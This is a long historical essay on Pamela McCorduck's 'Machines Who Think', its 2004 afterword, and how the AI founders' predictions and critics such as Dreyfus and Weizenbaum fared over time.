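# Pamela McCorduck's 2004 Afterword to "Machines Who Think" and the Record of Early AI Predictions

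## What is the 2004 afterword, and what kind of evidence does it offer?

*Machines Who Think* is a history of artificial intelligence (AI) by Pamela McCorduck, a British-born American writer. W. H. Freeman published it in 1979, when the field was a little over twenty years old and most of its founders were still at work. In 2004 A K Peters published a second edition, which reprints the 1979 text and adds an afterword of about 30,000 words on the 25 years since.

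In the 1970s the founders of AI and their critics predicted what machines would and would not come to do, and by 2004 several of those predictions could be checked. McCorduck knew most of the people involved and had recorded many of them on tape. In the afterword, she wrote about how things had turned out.

### McCorduck and the interviews

McCorduck (1940–2021) earned a degree in English literature at Berkeley in 1960 and came to AI through a job helping Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman prepare *Computers and Thought* (1963), an early collection of AI papers. She then worked as Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford. In 1969 she married the computer scientist Joseph Traub, who went on to head the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the founders of AI, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, taught. McCorduck taught English nearby at the University of Pittsburgh.

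In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) dates the idea for *Machines Who Think* to July 1973. She had been toying with a novel about the AI people she knew, and decided that a history would be easy because she could interview a few of them and splice the interviews together. Feigenbaum advised her to go light on detailed analysis and follow the genealogy of ideas and the personalities. John McCarthy, who had named the field in 1956, told her over lunch that it was too soon for a history because the major ideas had not yet emerged, though he then talked for nearly four hours.

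McCorduck received no public funding for the book, and the National Science Foundation pointed out that she was not a trained historian of science. An anonymous donor eventually paid for the travel and the transcripts. She learned only after publication that the money had come from Edward Fredkin of MIT, one of the people in the book.

The Chessprogramming wiki lists 36 interviewees. Besides Simon, Newell and McCarthy, they include Marvin Minsky of MIT, the programmer Cliff Shaw and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They also include two prominent critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum. McCorduck recorded the interviews in the mid-1970s, including Minsky's in October 1974 and Shaw's in June 1975. The tapes and transcripts are now in the archives at Carnegie Mellon.

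One story from these interviews shows both why they are useful and why they need to be read with care. Feigenbaum recalled Simon walking into a class in January 1956 and announcing that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine." When McCorduck repeated this to Simon, he laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" Simon had acted out the procedure by hand, with family members playing its parts, but no program was running that January, and months of coding followed.

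The Logic Theorist was a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. A program that tried every possible sequence of logical steps would run out of time, so its designers gave it heuristics, rules of thumb that limited the search to likely paths. It stored each theorem it encountered and used it in later proofs. For Theorem 2.85, it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish an article that listed the program as a co-author.

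Much of the founders' confidence rested on the Logic Theorist, an early success for symbolic AI, in which researchers try to build intelligence by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. Newell and Simon later generalized the idea, claiming that a physical symbol system, whether a brain or a computer, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Neural network researchers hoped instead to build intelligence from the neuron up. Simon told McCorduck that this was fine by him, and that the two camps were starting from opposite ends of the alphabet.

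### What the 1979 text left for time to test

The first edition has an unusual table of contents, with a few sentences of description under each chapter title. It works as a list of the questions that were open when the book went to press. Those most relevant to prediction, as McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, laid them out, are these:

- Chapter 7 tells how programmers taught computers to play chess and checkers. No program had yet beaten a world chess champion.
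- Chapter 10 takes up robots and the difficulty of general, as opposed to special-purpose, intelligence. Its examples are the General Problem Solver (Newell and Simon's successor to the Logic Theorist), McCarthy's Advice Taker, and Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI.
- Chapter 11 covers projects of the 1970s on understanding written and spoken language, along with parallel problems in vision.
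- Chapter 12 describes applied systems, chiefly DENDRAL, a program that assisted organic chemists. McCorduck closed the chapter by observing that nobody had yet had the resources to move such programs out of the laboratory on a large scale.
- Chapters 8, 9 and 13 deal with the critics. Mortimer Taube, author of *Computers and Common Sense*, comes first. Dreyfus gets a chapter to himself, and Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* leads into the question of whether people should build thinking machines at all.

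In her summary of the Dreyfus chapter, McCorduck reports that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess and that researchers continued to meet his demands, then adds "(Or do they?)". She was clearly not neutral between the two sides, but she left open whether researchers were meeting his demands.

In the last chapter, McCorduck appraises what she calls the central scientific claim of AI, that embodying symbols in a physical system is a key to understanding mind, as evolution was to understanding biology. She then speculates about future directions. She got the comparison with evolution from Newell. In her memoir, she describes him trying it out during an interview, seeing her face light up, and saying, "You like that." On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Pamela McCorduck* episode, she later called the chapter "very wishy-washy, frankly," and said that when she finished the book she did not know whether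 the field would succeed.

### How the 2004 edition came about, and what is in it

Simon had pressed for the book to return to print. A few months before his death in February 2001, he sent McCorduck an email, which she quotes on her web page for the new edition, *Machines Who Think* (McCorduck, 2004). He wrote that more machines were thinking every day and that he expected every one of them to want a copy. He added that soccer-playing robots alone should account for a first printing.

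According to the publisher's contents list, the 2004 edition of McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* has a foreword and a timeline on the mechanization of thinking before the original text, and the afterword and a timeline on the evolution of intelligence after it. One timeline covers AI in the narrow sense, and the other places AI in the whole history of how people have gathered, organized and passed on information. McCorduck thought AI's place in that history had become visible only with the World Wide Web.

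In the foreword, McCorduck tells the story of the book, beginning with McCarthy's emergency landing in a small plane in Alaska. She dates the landing to the early summer of 1974, though her memoir, which draws on her journals, puts it before the lunch of July 1973. The slip is harmless, but it is a reason to check any date in the new material that matters to a forecast.

A fair amount of the afterword's subject matter is on record, along with some of its order. In a sentence she chose to publish from it, McCorduck describes AI at the turn of the 1980s as "a celebrity science," caught up in publicity and commercial excitement. Later writers cite page 423 of the edition for her "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI with its unsolved problems. Ten pages later, she discusses game-playing programs and the complaint that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess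 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on brute force. She also wrote about meeting some intelligent robots in the summer of 2003, a passage some readers found too negative. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in *Pamela McCorduck* (dusan, 2016) on the online library Monoskop, the afterword covers both the "scientific and its public faces" of the field and its slow, unsteady move into everyday life.

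AI went through a boom and bust in those 25 years. By 1985 corporations were spending more than a billion dollars on AI, much of it on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these systems collapsed. An AI winter followed, a period when funding for AI and public confidence in it fall after high expectations. The phrase goes back to a panel at a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where researchers warned that business enthusiasm had become excessive.

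Many accounts place an earlier AI winter in the mid-1970s, when McCorduck was doing her interviews. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this. Membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. McCorduck's memory of the interviews is closer to Haigh's view. She describes scientists "in robust middle age," whose explanations were spontaneous, provisional and often fun.

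McCorduck's page for the 2004 edition describes only the original interviews and mentions no new ones for the afterword. Newell had died in July 1992 and Simon in 2001, so she could not have interviewed either of them for it. Anything the afterword reports of their later thinking must come from what they published, from letters and email, or from McCorduck's recollection of conversations. She could draw on Newell's 1987 William James Lectures at Harvard, on his theory of the mind, and on Simon's 1991 autobiography. McCarthy and Minsky were still alive in 2004. McCorduck had lunch with McCarthy in New York in September 2002, but as a friend, and nothing suggests that she recorded the conversation.

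The question-and-answer section on McCorduck's web page is separate from the afterword and slightly later. In it, McCorduck discusses a race for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in March 2004, the month after *Nature* reviewed the book.

### How far to trust it

McCorduck was openly an insider, and she subtitled the book "a personal inquiry." According to her memoir, Simon stopped at her house for a sherry almost every week on his walk home, and the Simons and the Newells belonged to her monthly discussion group. She writes that at the start she was agnostic about AI and could not judge its scientific importance, but she "easily gave them the benefit of the doubt." By November 1974 she was becoming less agnostic.

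Nobody has described "Machines Who Think" as following a method. To score a set of forecasts fairly, an author has to say in advance how the forecasts were chosen and what would count as success. Neither the chapter summaries of the 1979 text nor McCorduck's descriptions of the afterword give a rule for either. McCorduck included predictions where they helped tell the story. Those were most likely the ones people were still arguing about, such as the four that Simon presented in 1957 with a ten-year deadline. The book therefore probably leaves out many dull forecasts that came true or were quietly forgotten.

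Philip Mirowski, an economist and historian of science at the University of Notre Dame, criticized the book in *AI Magazine*. He thought that Simon's viewpoint dominated the 1979 text "in ways both big and small." He saw it in the central place McCorduck gave to symbol processing, in her disdain for philosophers, and in her choice of a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College as the turning point. He noted that she had admitted the account was personal but had not revealed how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had influenced it.

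Mirowski's main criticism was that McCorduck left out part of AI's history. Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions in armies and companies, such as those about logistics or scheduling. According to Mirowski, AI split off from it in the 1950s, when Newell and Simon wanted to tackle the ill-defined problems that generals and chief executives face. In his account, the founders had two aims, to simulate human thought and to build tools that would help people do their jobs, and they deliberately kept the difference vague. McCorduck told the story of the first aim, but Mirowski argued that the second had done more to keep paying clients loyal, including the military sponsors on whom early AI depended.

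The evidence for this is good, and much of it comes from McCorduck's own tapes. Shaw told her in 1975 that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, but she did not follow it up. Even in the memoir, Simon tells her that he and Newell came out of the "behavioral sciences, economics, and operations research." The choice of story also affects how the predictions look, because by 2004 AI had been succeeding for years at producing useful tools but was still far from a machine that thinks like a person.

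Mirowski was reviewing the 1979 text, however. The review's heading lists the 375-page Freeman edition, and the magazine appeared in winter 2003, before the new edition came out. His criticism therefore applies in full to the reprinted chapters and only by extension to the afterword. McCorduck nevertheless lists the review first among "recent commentary about the 25th anniversary edition," dates it to winter 2004, and quotes only its opening compliments. The publisher's catalogue entry for her book also carries an endorsement from Simon dated March 2004, three years after his death.

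The interviews are still valuable. McCorduck recorded the founders before they knew how the field would develop, which no later historian can do. She also kept the tapes, so a critic like Mirowski could use her evidence against her. The 1979 text is about as good a source as exists for what the founders expected in the mid-1970s and how they explained forecasts that had already failed. The afterword instead offers one well-placed observer's judgment of how things had gone.

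Reviews in 2004 were mostly warm. *Nature* recommended the book for its account of how the pioneers worked, which belongs to the older part. Richard Ennals, reviewing the book for *AI and Society* in *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), thought it "brave" to reprint a technical book unchanged after 25 years, above all in a field with such hopes and disappointments. He also recalled that McCorduck and Feigenbaum had written *The Fifth Generation* (1983), which used the threat of Japanese competition to stir up American interest in AI. McCorduck had therefore helped along the commercial frenzy of the early 1980s that her afterword describes.

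The *Scientific American* reviewer made the strongest claim for the predictions, writing that the "enormous, if stealthy, influence of AI" bore out many of the wonders foretold in the 1979 text. The reviewer may well be right about AI's influence, but the sentence as McCorduck quotes it includes no specific forecast or deadline.

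## How had the founders' predictions fared by 2004?

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the text as their joint work. It contains the ten-year predictions, four forecasts that critics of AI went on quoting for decades. Within ten years, Simon said:

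1. A digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition."
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem."
3. A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value."
4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs," or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

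The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the speech but cuts the psychology prediction off after "qualitative statements." Without the missing words, almost any theory in psychology would fit the prediction, because almost all of them are qualitative statements of some kind.

The deadline was November 1967, or early 1968 counting from publication. In the same speech, Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that prediction, so it can't be called overdue.

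### Why ten years seemed enough

Simon and Newell began by distinguishing well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. People can state a well-structured problem, such as production scheduling, in numbers and solve it with a known, practical computation. In an ill-structured problem, the variables may be words, the goal may be vague, or no practical procedure may exist. Their example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. They said that most important decisions in organizations were ill-structured and that operations research had made little progress on them.

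They believed that heuristics, which had worked for the Logic Theorist, had removed the obstacle. They were also using the program to predict how people solve the same problems. If human intuition and insight consisted of heuristic search, a large, fast computer could have them too. Moving from logic to chess or management would then mostly require writing more programs.

They could also cite other people's programs. One, by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, had learned to tell two printed characters apart. A computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers." The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which Simon believed used Palestrina's counterpoint, and a judge he trusted found it aesthetically interesting. But Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

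The chess, theorem and music predictions therefore all extended something that computers were already doing in a small way. Their weak point was the timetable, which Simon based partly on the pace of research. The Logic Theorist had been running for less than two years, a short period from which to estimate that pace.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions almost at once, and he was right at least about the dates. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his view that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist," and addressed the three charges in turn.

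### Grading the four

One sensible way to grade these forecasts is by deadline, counting a forecast as right only if the event happened by the stated date. The other is by occurrence, counting it as right if the event happened at all and recording how late it was.

| Prediction | Best candidate before 2004 | By deadline (1967) | By occurrence, 2004 | By occurrence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, 1997 | Missed | Happened, about 30 years late | Happened |
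| Important new theorem | A program proves the Robbins conjecture, 1996 | Missed | Not yet | Happened on most readings, about 59 years late |
| Music that critics value | David Cope's composing programs, 1980s and 1990s | Missed | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case |
| Psychology as programs | Soar, Newell's program for modeling thought | Missed | No | No |

Chess is the clearest case. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, about 40 years after the forecast rather than the predicted 10. Opinion had shifted back and forth in the meantime. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would defeat the best human player. Five years later, two machines from Carnegie Mellon beat respected grandmasters, and IBM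 became interested.

Some pessimists were still wrong a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott admitted telling his students, after Kasparov won the first match in 1996, that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

One objection to counting Deep Blue is pedantic but has some force. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) argued that the machine would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the world championship, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. Three more matches between programs and leading players ended in draws in 2002 and 2003. So by 2004 a computer had beaten the champion, but one could still reasonably doubt that computers were the better players. Ordinary desktop programs removed that doubt in 2005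 and 2006, and a chess program on a phone can now beat anyone.

The theorem prediction is harder to grade because the computer must discover the theorem as well as prove it, and the theorem must be new and important. The best-known candidate is the Robbins conjecture, which says that a few simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for about 60 years. In October 1996, EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved it after running for eight days.

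The conjecture came from Herbert Robbins, however, not from EQP. Steve Winker, working partly by hand and partly by machine, had then found two simpler conditions, either of which would settle it, and EQP proved one of them. People also disagreed about how much the result mattered. *breakthrough in AI*, a post from December 1996, placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic.

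The four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, was certainly important. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computing. But they supplied the strategy, and the computer checked some 1,500 cases.

In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, the computer scientist Simon Colton reviewed the candidates as of 2002. Some programs had proved important theorems but had not discovered them. Another program, Graffiti, had produced conjectures in graph theory that led to more than 60 papers, but it could not prove them. A few programs had done both, for example by finding new theorems in plane geometry, but mathematicians did not regard the results as important. Colton concluded that no computer had yet met the whole prediction. This seems right, and requiring both discovery and proof is a fairer test than asking only whether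 a computer had proved something hard.

The prediction has since come true on all but the strictest reading. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) reported that one of the company's models had found the core algorithm with no human input. Colton had asked for a computer that both discovers and proves an important theorem. People had posed the question, as with the Robbins conjecture, but the model itself found the algorithm, which the hypothesis had ruled out. A 2011 blog post, *Are Mathematicians in Jeopardy*, had playfully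 imagined an IBM machine claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on February 22, 2026, and the real proof, made with AI, came that November.

Simon's prediction about music is hard to assess because its standard was unclear. In 1957 he already had a judge who found the ILLIAC's output interesting, so he was predicting only a step up from "interesting" to "considerable aesthetic value," and he did not say which critics had to agree. Still, progress was slow. In 1984, 17 years after the deadline, a student of Marvin Minsky's at MIT was still working on a program to improvise Scott Joplin rags around a given melody.

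The best candidate before 2004 is the work of composer David Cope, whose programs analyzed the scores of composers such as Bach and produced new pieces in their styles. A critic who enjoyed one of these pieces could still give the credit to Bach. By 2026, programs write songs for anyone who asks, but people still argue about the songs' artistic value.

The prediction about psychology fared worst. The best example in its favor is Newell's own Soar, a program meant as a single theory of how people think. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) trace the path from the Logic Theorist to Soar in *The Research of Allen Newell*. Psychologists did adopt the idea of the mind as an information processor, which on a loose reading is what Simon foresaw. But he said "most theories," and in 2004 most psychologists did not write their theories as programs or as statements about programs, nor do they now.

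### Any work a man can do, and a solution within a generation

Two broader forecasts often appear beside the ten-year predictions. In one, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Heritage article from the early 2000s, gives the deadline as 1985, which fits the forecast's usual date of 1965. However, Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, dates it to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. Machines could not do all the work a person can do in either year.

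The sentence comes from a discussion of comparative advantage, the principle that each party does the tasks at which it is relatively best. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. For this reason Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence. The context softens the economic forecast, since Simon was not predicting that people would have no work. It softens the technical forecast less, because Simon began the sentence with the word "Technologically," and comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines can do all of them.

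In a 1967 book, Minsky wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" (p. 2). If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The word "substantially" leaves some room for argument, but not enough to make the forecast correct. On her web page for the 2004 edition, McCorduck answered "Not yet" to the question of whether general-purpose machines as smart as humans existed.

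An even bolder forecast attributed to Minsky probably should not be counted as his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In chapter 10 of the 1979 text, McCorduck reported that AI researchers felt Darrach had victimized them with "outright lies," and that Minsky had written a long rebuttal. Darrach also described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, though a project member said nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach.

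### What McCorduck and the founders said later

McCorduck takes up the complaint about brute force on page 433 of the afterword. The complaint is about whether Deep Blue's victory counted as intelligence and does not address how late the victory came. On her web page, McCorduck wrote that the chess goal had taken fifty years from when scientists first proposed it. Because she measured from that proposal, Simon's missed deadline does not come up.

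In the 2004 edition, McCorduck also reports the computer designer Danny Hillis's memory of arriving at the MIT AI Lab as a freshman in 1974, when the field was growing explosively and general intelligence seemed near. After he returned to the lab for graduate work, he found that "the problems were looking more difficult." This passage is almost certainly from the afterword, since Hillis was looking back on years that had barely ended when the 1979 text went to press.

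McCorduck, a close friend of Simon's, gave her bluntest verdict in *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of her 2019 memoir. She writes that Simon had explained the four predictions for the original book "not entirely convincingly." Of the claim that machines would do any human job within twenty years, she says, "not in twenty years; not in fifty." She suggests that his competitiveness was part of what drove him to "such farfetched stuff." These later remarks are not evidence of what she wrote in 2004.

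The founders disagreed about how badly they had done. In *The State of the Art*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) interviewed John McCarthy at an AI convention that year. McCarthy said things had gone more slowly than he had hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected." He compared AI to genetics, which had taken about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

McCarthy may have remembered his own record too favorably. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963, aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought."

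Minsky changed his tone the most. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. In May 1993 he told the science writer John Horgan that AI had faltered because researchers suffered from "physics envy," a wish to reduce the brain to simple formulas. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) also reports that he dismissed the MIT laboratory he had founded as not a serious research institution at that moment. In May 2003 Wired News reported a speech in which he said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s." He blamed the researchers, though, and did not conclude that the goal was out of reach.

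Simon stood by his predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He wrote that in the same position he would make them again, "and for the same reasons," and joked in brackets that "Some people never seem to learn."

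Simon's view of the dates is hard to accept. He put "within ten years" into all four predictions, so the deadline was part of each claim, and he missed it every time. Even if we ignore the deadline, only one prediction had clearly come true by the time he wrote the email.

The part about "the same reasons" is weaker still. His main reason was that heuristic programs would solve problems somewhat as people do. Kasparov pointed out in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Deep Blue won by evaluating 200 million moves a second, which was hardly what the pioneers had imagined. In theorem proving, Simon himself complained to Colton that the heuristic approach had dwindled. Researchers had largely replaced it with methods that are sure to find a proof eventually but often run out of time on hard problems. (Colton dates the remark to 2002, a year after Simon's death,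 so the conversation must have been earlier.)

Simon's predictions hold up better as claims about what computers could ever do. Plenty of educated people in 1957 would have said a machine could never beat a chess champion or prove an important theorem, and they were more wrong than he was. He also made predictions that others could check, which few of his colleagues did. But anyone who planned a budget or a career around his dates would have been badly misled.

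### Were these forecasts typical?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and many of the original sources to find out how overoptimistic the early researchers had been. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Only five of the 65 published forecasts he looked at, which were of human-level AI or something like it, came from the earliest AI scientists. Most early papers in the field gave no timetable at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with doubts were less inclined to publish them.

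Like Simon and Minsky, the mathematician and former cryptographer I. J. Good made early predictions about machines. In 1962 he guessed that they would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

But well-placed people disagreed with them at the time. Claude Shannon, a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false." Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted." When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually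 do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

The only early survey dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. Minsky's "within a generation" would have put him at the optimistic end of this group. But the survey came five years after Simon's deadline had passed, which may have made some respondents more cautious, so it cannot show what they would have said in 1957.

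Muehlhauser also thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up agreeing with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when Hubert Dreyfus published his first long critique of AI. Muehlhauser made this guess in 2016, knowing how the predictions had turned out, but the skeptical arguments he relies on were all in print before Simon's ten years were up.

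## How had the critics fared, and did successes stop counting as intelligence?

The critics in the 1979 text disagreed with AI's founders in different ways. Mortimer Taube said machines cannot think. Joseph Weizenbaum thought they might, but said people should not build them. Hubert Dreyfus said the methods of the time would not produce intelligence, but he often wrote as if no computer could ever be intelligent. People still argue over whether he was right.

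One working program can refute a claim that machines cannot do something, while years of failure only make the claim more plausible. If the claim is that a particular method will fail, only a working program that uses that method can refute it. A program's success or failure cannot settle whether people ought to have built it.

### Taube and Weizenbaum

McCorduck called Taube "the first extremist" among the critics. In his 1961 book, *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*, he argued that computers can only follow formal procedures, and that thinking and translating are not formal procedures. John von Neumann, who helped design the first computers, also held that they would never think, so the view was not confined to laymen. Taube was wrong about translation, although the garbled output of free translation programs on the Web still lent his view some support in 2004.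 Whether machines could think depended on what people would accept as thinking.

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* retells the best-known story about it, in which his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private.

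Weizenbaum's quarrel with the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby shows that his objection depended little on what programs could do. Colby wanted to offer automated therapy to hospital patients who were lucky to see a psychiatrist once a month. According to McCorduck, Weizenbaum held that no machine should interfere in therapy, even if that left patients with none.

He did support the moral case with predictions that can be checked. He warned that AI could bring about another Holocaust. McCorduck replied that the most repressive governments of the day, in China and the Soviet Union, managed with ballpoint pens and guns. In her memoir she conceded that he had been prophetic about companies and governments using AI to track people, though she had been unsympathetic to him. In the 1979 text she had suggested that he took up ethics because his own research had stalled, which would not refute him even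 if it were true.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when he began writing about AI. In 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired him for the summer, and he wrote *Alchemy and AI*, a report comparing the field to attempts to turn base metals into gold. His colleagues in AI were so angry that Weizenbaum, who disagreed with Dreyfus, made a point of being seen at lunch with him.

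Dreyfus's main argument, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), concerned relevance. AI researchers, he argued, had assumed that people could write out all knowledge as explicit rules applied to separate facts. He traced this idea to Plato and Leibniz and considered it only a hypothesis. In his view, people see a situation as already meaningful because they have bodies, needs and habits, so they notice what is relevant without going through everything that is not. A computer that works by rules would need more rules to decide when the first ones applied, and then rules for those.

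He attributed four assumptions to the field:

- The brain works by something like on-off switches.
- The mind follows formal rules.
- People can formalize all knowledge.
- The world consists of independent facts.

Few researchers still believed the assumption about switches by the time the book came out. John McCarthy did not need the assumption about the mind, since he cared only about whether a machine could represent what people know, regardless of how people do it.

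In the preface, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard quotes Dreyfus as allowing that someone could in principle build "an artificial embodied agent" from parts sufficiently like a human being's. Dreyfus's target was the digital computer, which Oettinger took him to think was limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body." His argument can be read narrowly, as saying that programs made of explicit rules would fail, or broadly, as saying that no program on a digital computer would succeed, however it worked. Dreyfus's title suggests the broad reading, and he kept the title, with one word added, for the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

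In the 1965 report, Dreyfus said that no chess program could yet play a decent game, and he enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old had beaten the leading one. In 1967 one of his opponents, Seymour Papert of MIT, arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A computing society's bulletin ran a headline ending "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus."

Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess. He had a point, since he had been describing the programs of 1965, and his loss to Mac Hack, a later program, showed only that it could beat one amateur. But his report also listed the failure to produce a chess champion as evidence of trouble for the whole approach, and he did not expect clever search on faster machines to produce one. By 1997 it had produced Deep Blue, so he was wrong about the more important part.

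Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gave a section of the preface to separating the empirical parts of Dreyfus's case from the a priori ones. It's a useful distinction, because most of the empirical parts did better than chess. Dreyfus was right that the founders would miss their dates. He was also largely right about how experts think. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, describes two studies of chess players that support him:

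- In 1938 the Dutch chess master and psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. The top players considered no more possibilities than those just below them, but they went straight to the good ones.
- Neil Charness, a psychologist, followed a player over nine years from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. The player analyzed positions no more extensively at the end than at the start, but knew far more about them.

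However, these findings are about people. They show that Deep Blue did not play as people do, but they do not show whether a machine has to.

Dreyfus's point about common sense was also holding up in 2004. The best-known attempt to prove him wrong was CYC, Doug Lenat's project to enter everyday human knowledge into a vast electronic encyclopedia. Lenat's team had worked on it for twenty years, but no machine yet had the common sense of a child. Some researchers in robotics and neural networks had come to hold views like Dreyfus's. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote in 1993 that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments."

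McCorduck's later verdict that Dreyfus's contributions were "finally inconsequential" is therefore too harsh. She was fairer in the 1979 text, where she asked why AI researchers had not tried harder to contradict him if he was so wrongheaded. She also thought his mockery had driven away the people he might have enlightened.

The two of them fell out again over the 2004 edition. McCorduck asked to reuse her quotations from his book. By her account he refused and said he was considering suing her for defamation, and the edition was published without the quotations. So the reprint was not quite the unchanged text that Ennals praised.

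Dreyfus then phoned in to a San Francisco radio program where McCorduck was promoting the book. In DARPA's race for driverless cars that March, the best entry had covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, and he offered this as proof of what machines could never do. McCorduck replied that the best car might go ten miles the next year and fifteen later. Several cars finished the 2005 race. Dreyfus had been wrong to treat the first attempt as a limit, and McCorduck had also guessed far too low, even though she was defending the optimists.

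### The odd paradox

Defenders of AI often replied to critics that once a program can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. McCorduck made two versions of this argument, which later writers tend to treat as one.

On page 204 of the 2004 edition, McCorduck remarks that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The chapter on Dreyfus begins at about page 211, so the remark comes from the chapter before it, in the reprinted 1979 text.

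The odd paradox itself is on page 423, almost certainly in the afterword, since McCorduck is discussing Deep Blue ten pages later. This version is about where successful programs go. Credit card checks, an example from McCorduck's web page, show how it works:

1. People think that a task, such as judging whether a card payment looks suspicious, takes intelligence.
2. Researchers write a program that does it.
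3. Banks adopt the program, and it becomes a part of banking.
4. AI researchers turn to problems they have not solved, and outsiders judge the field by those.

This account doesn't require anyone to change their mind about what intelligence is. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often misquoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, which fits page 423. His own version was that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet, which fits page 204.

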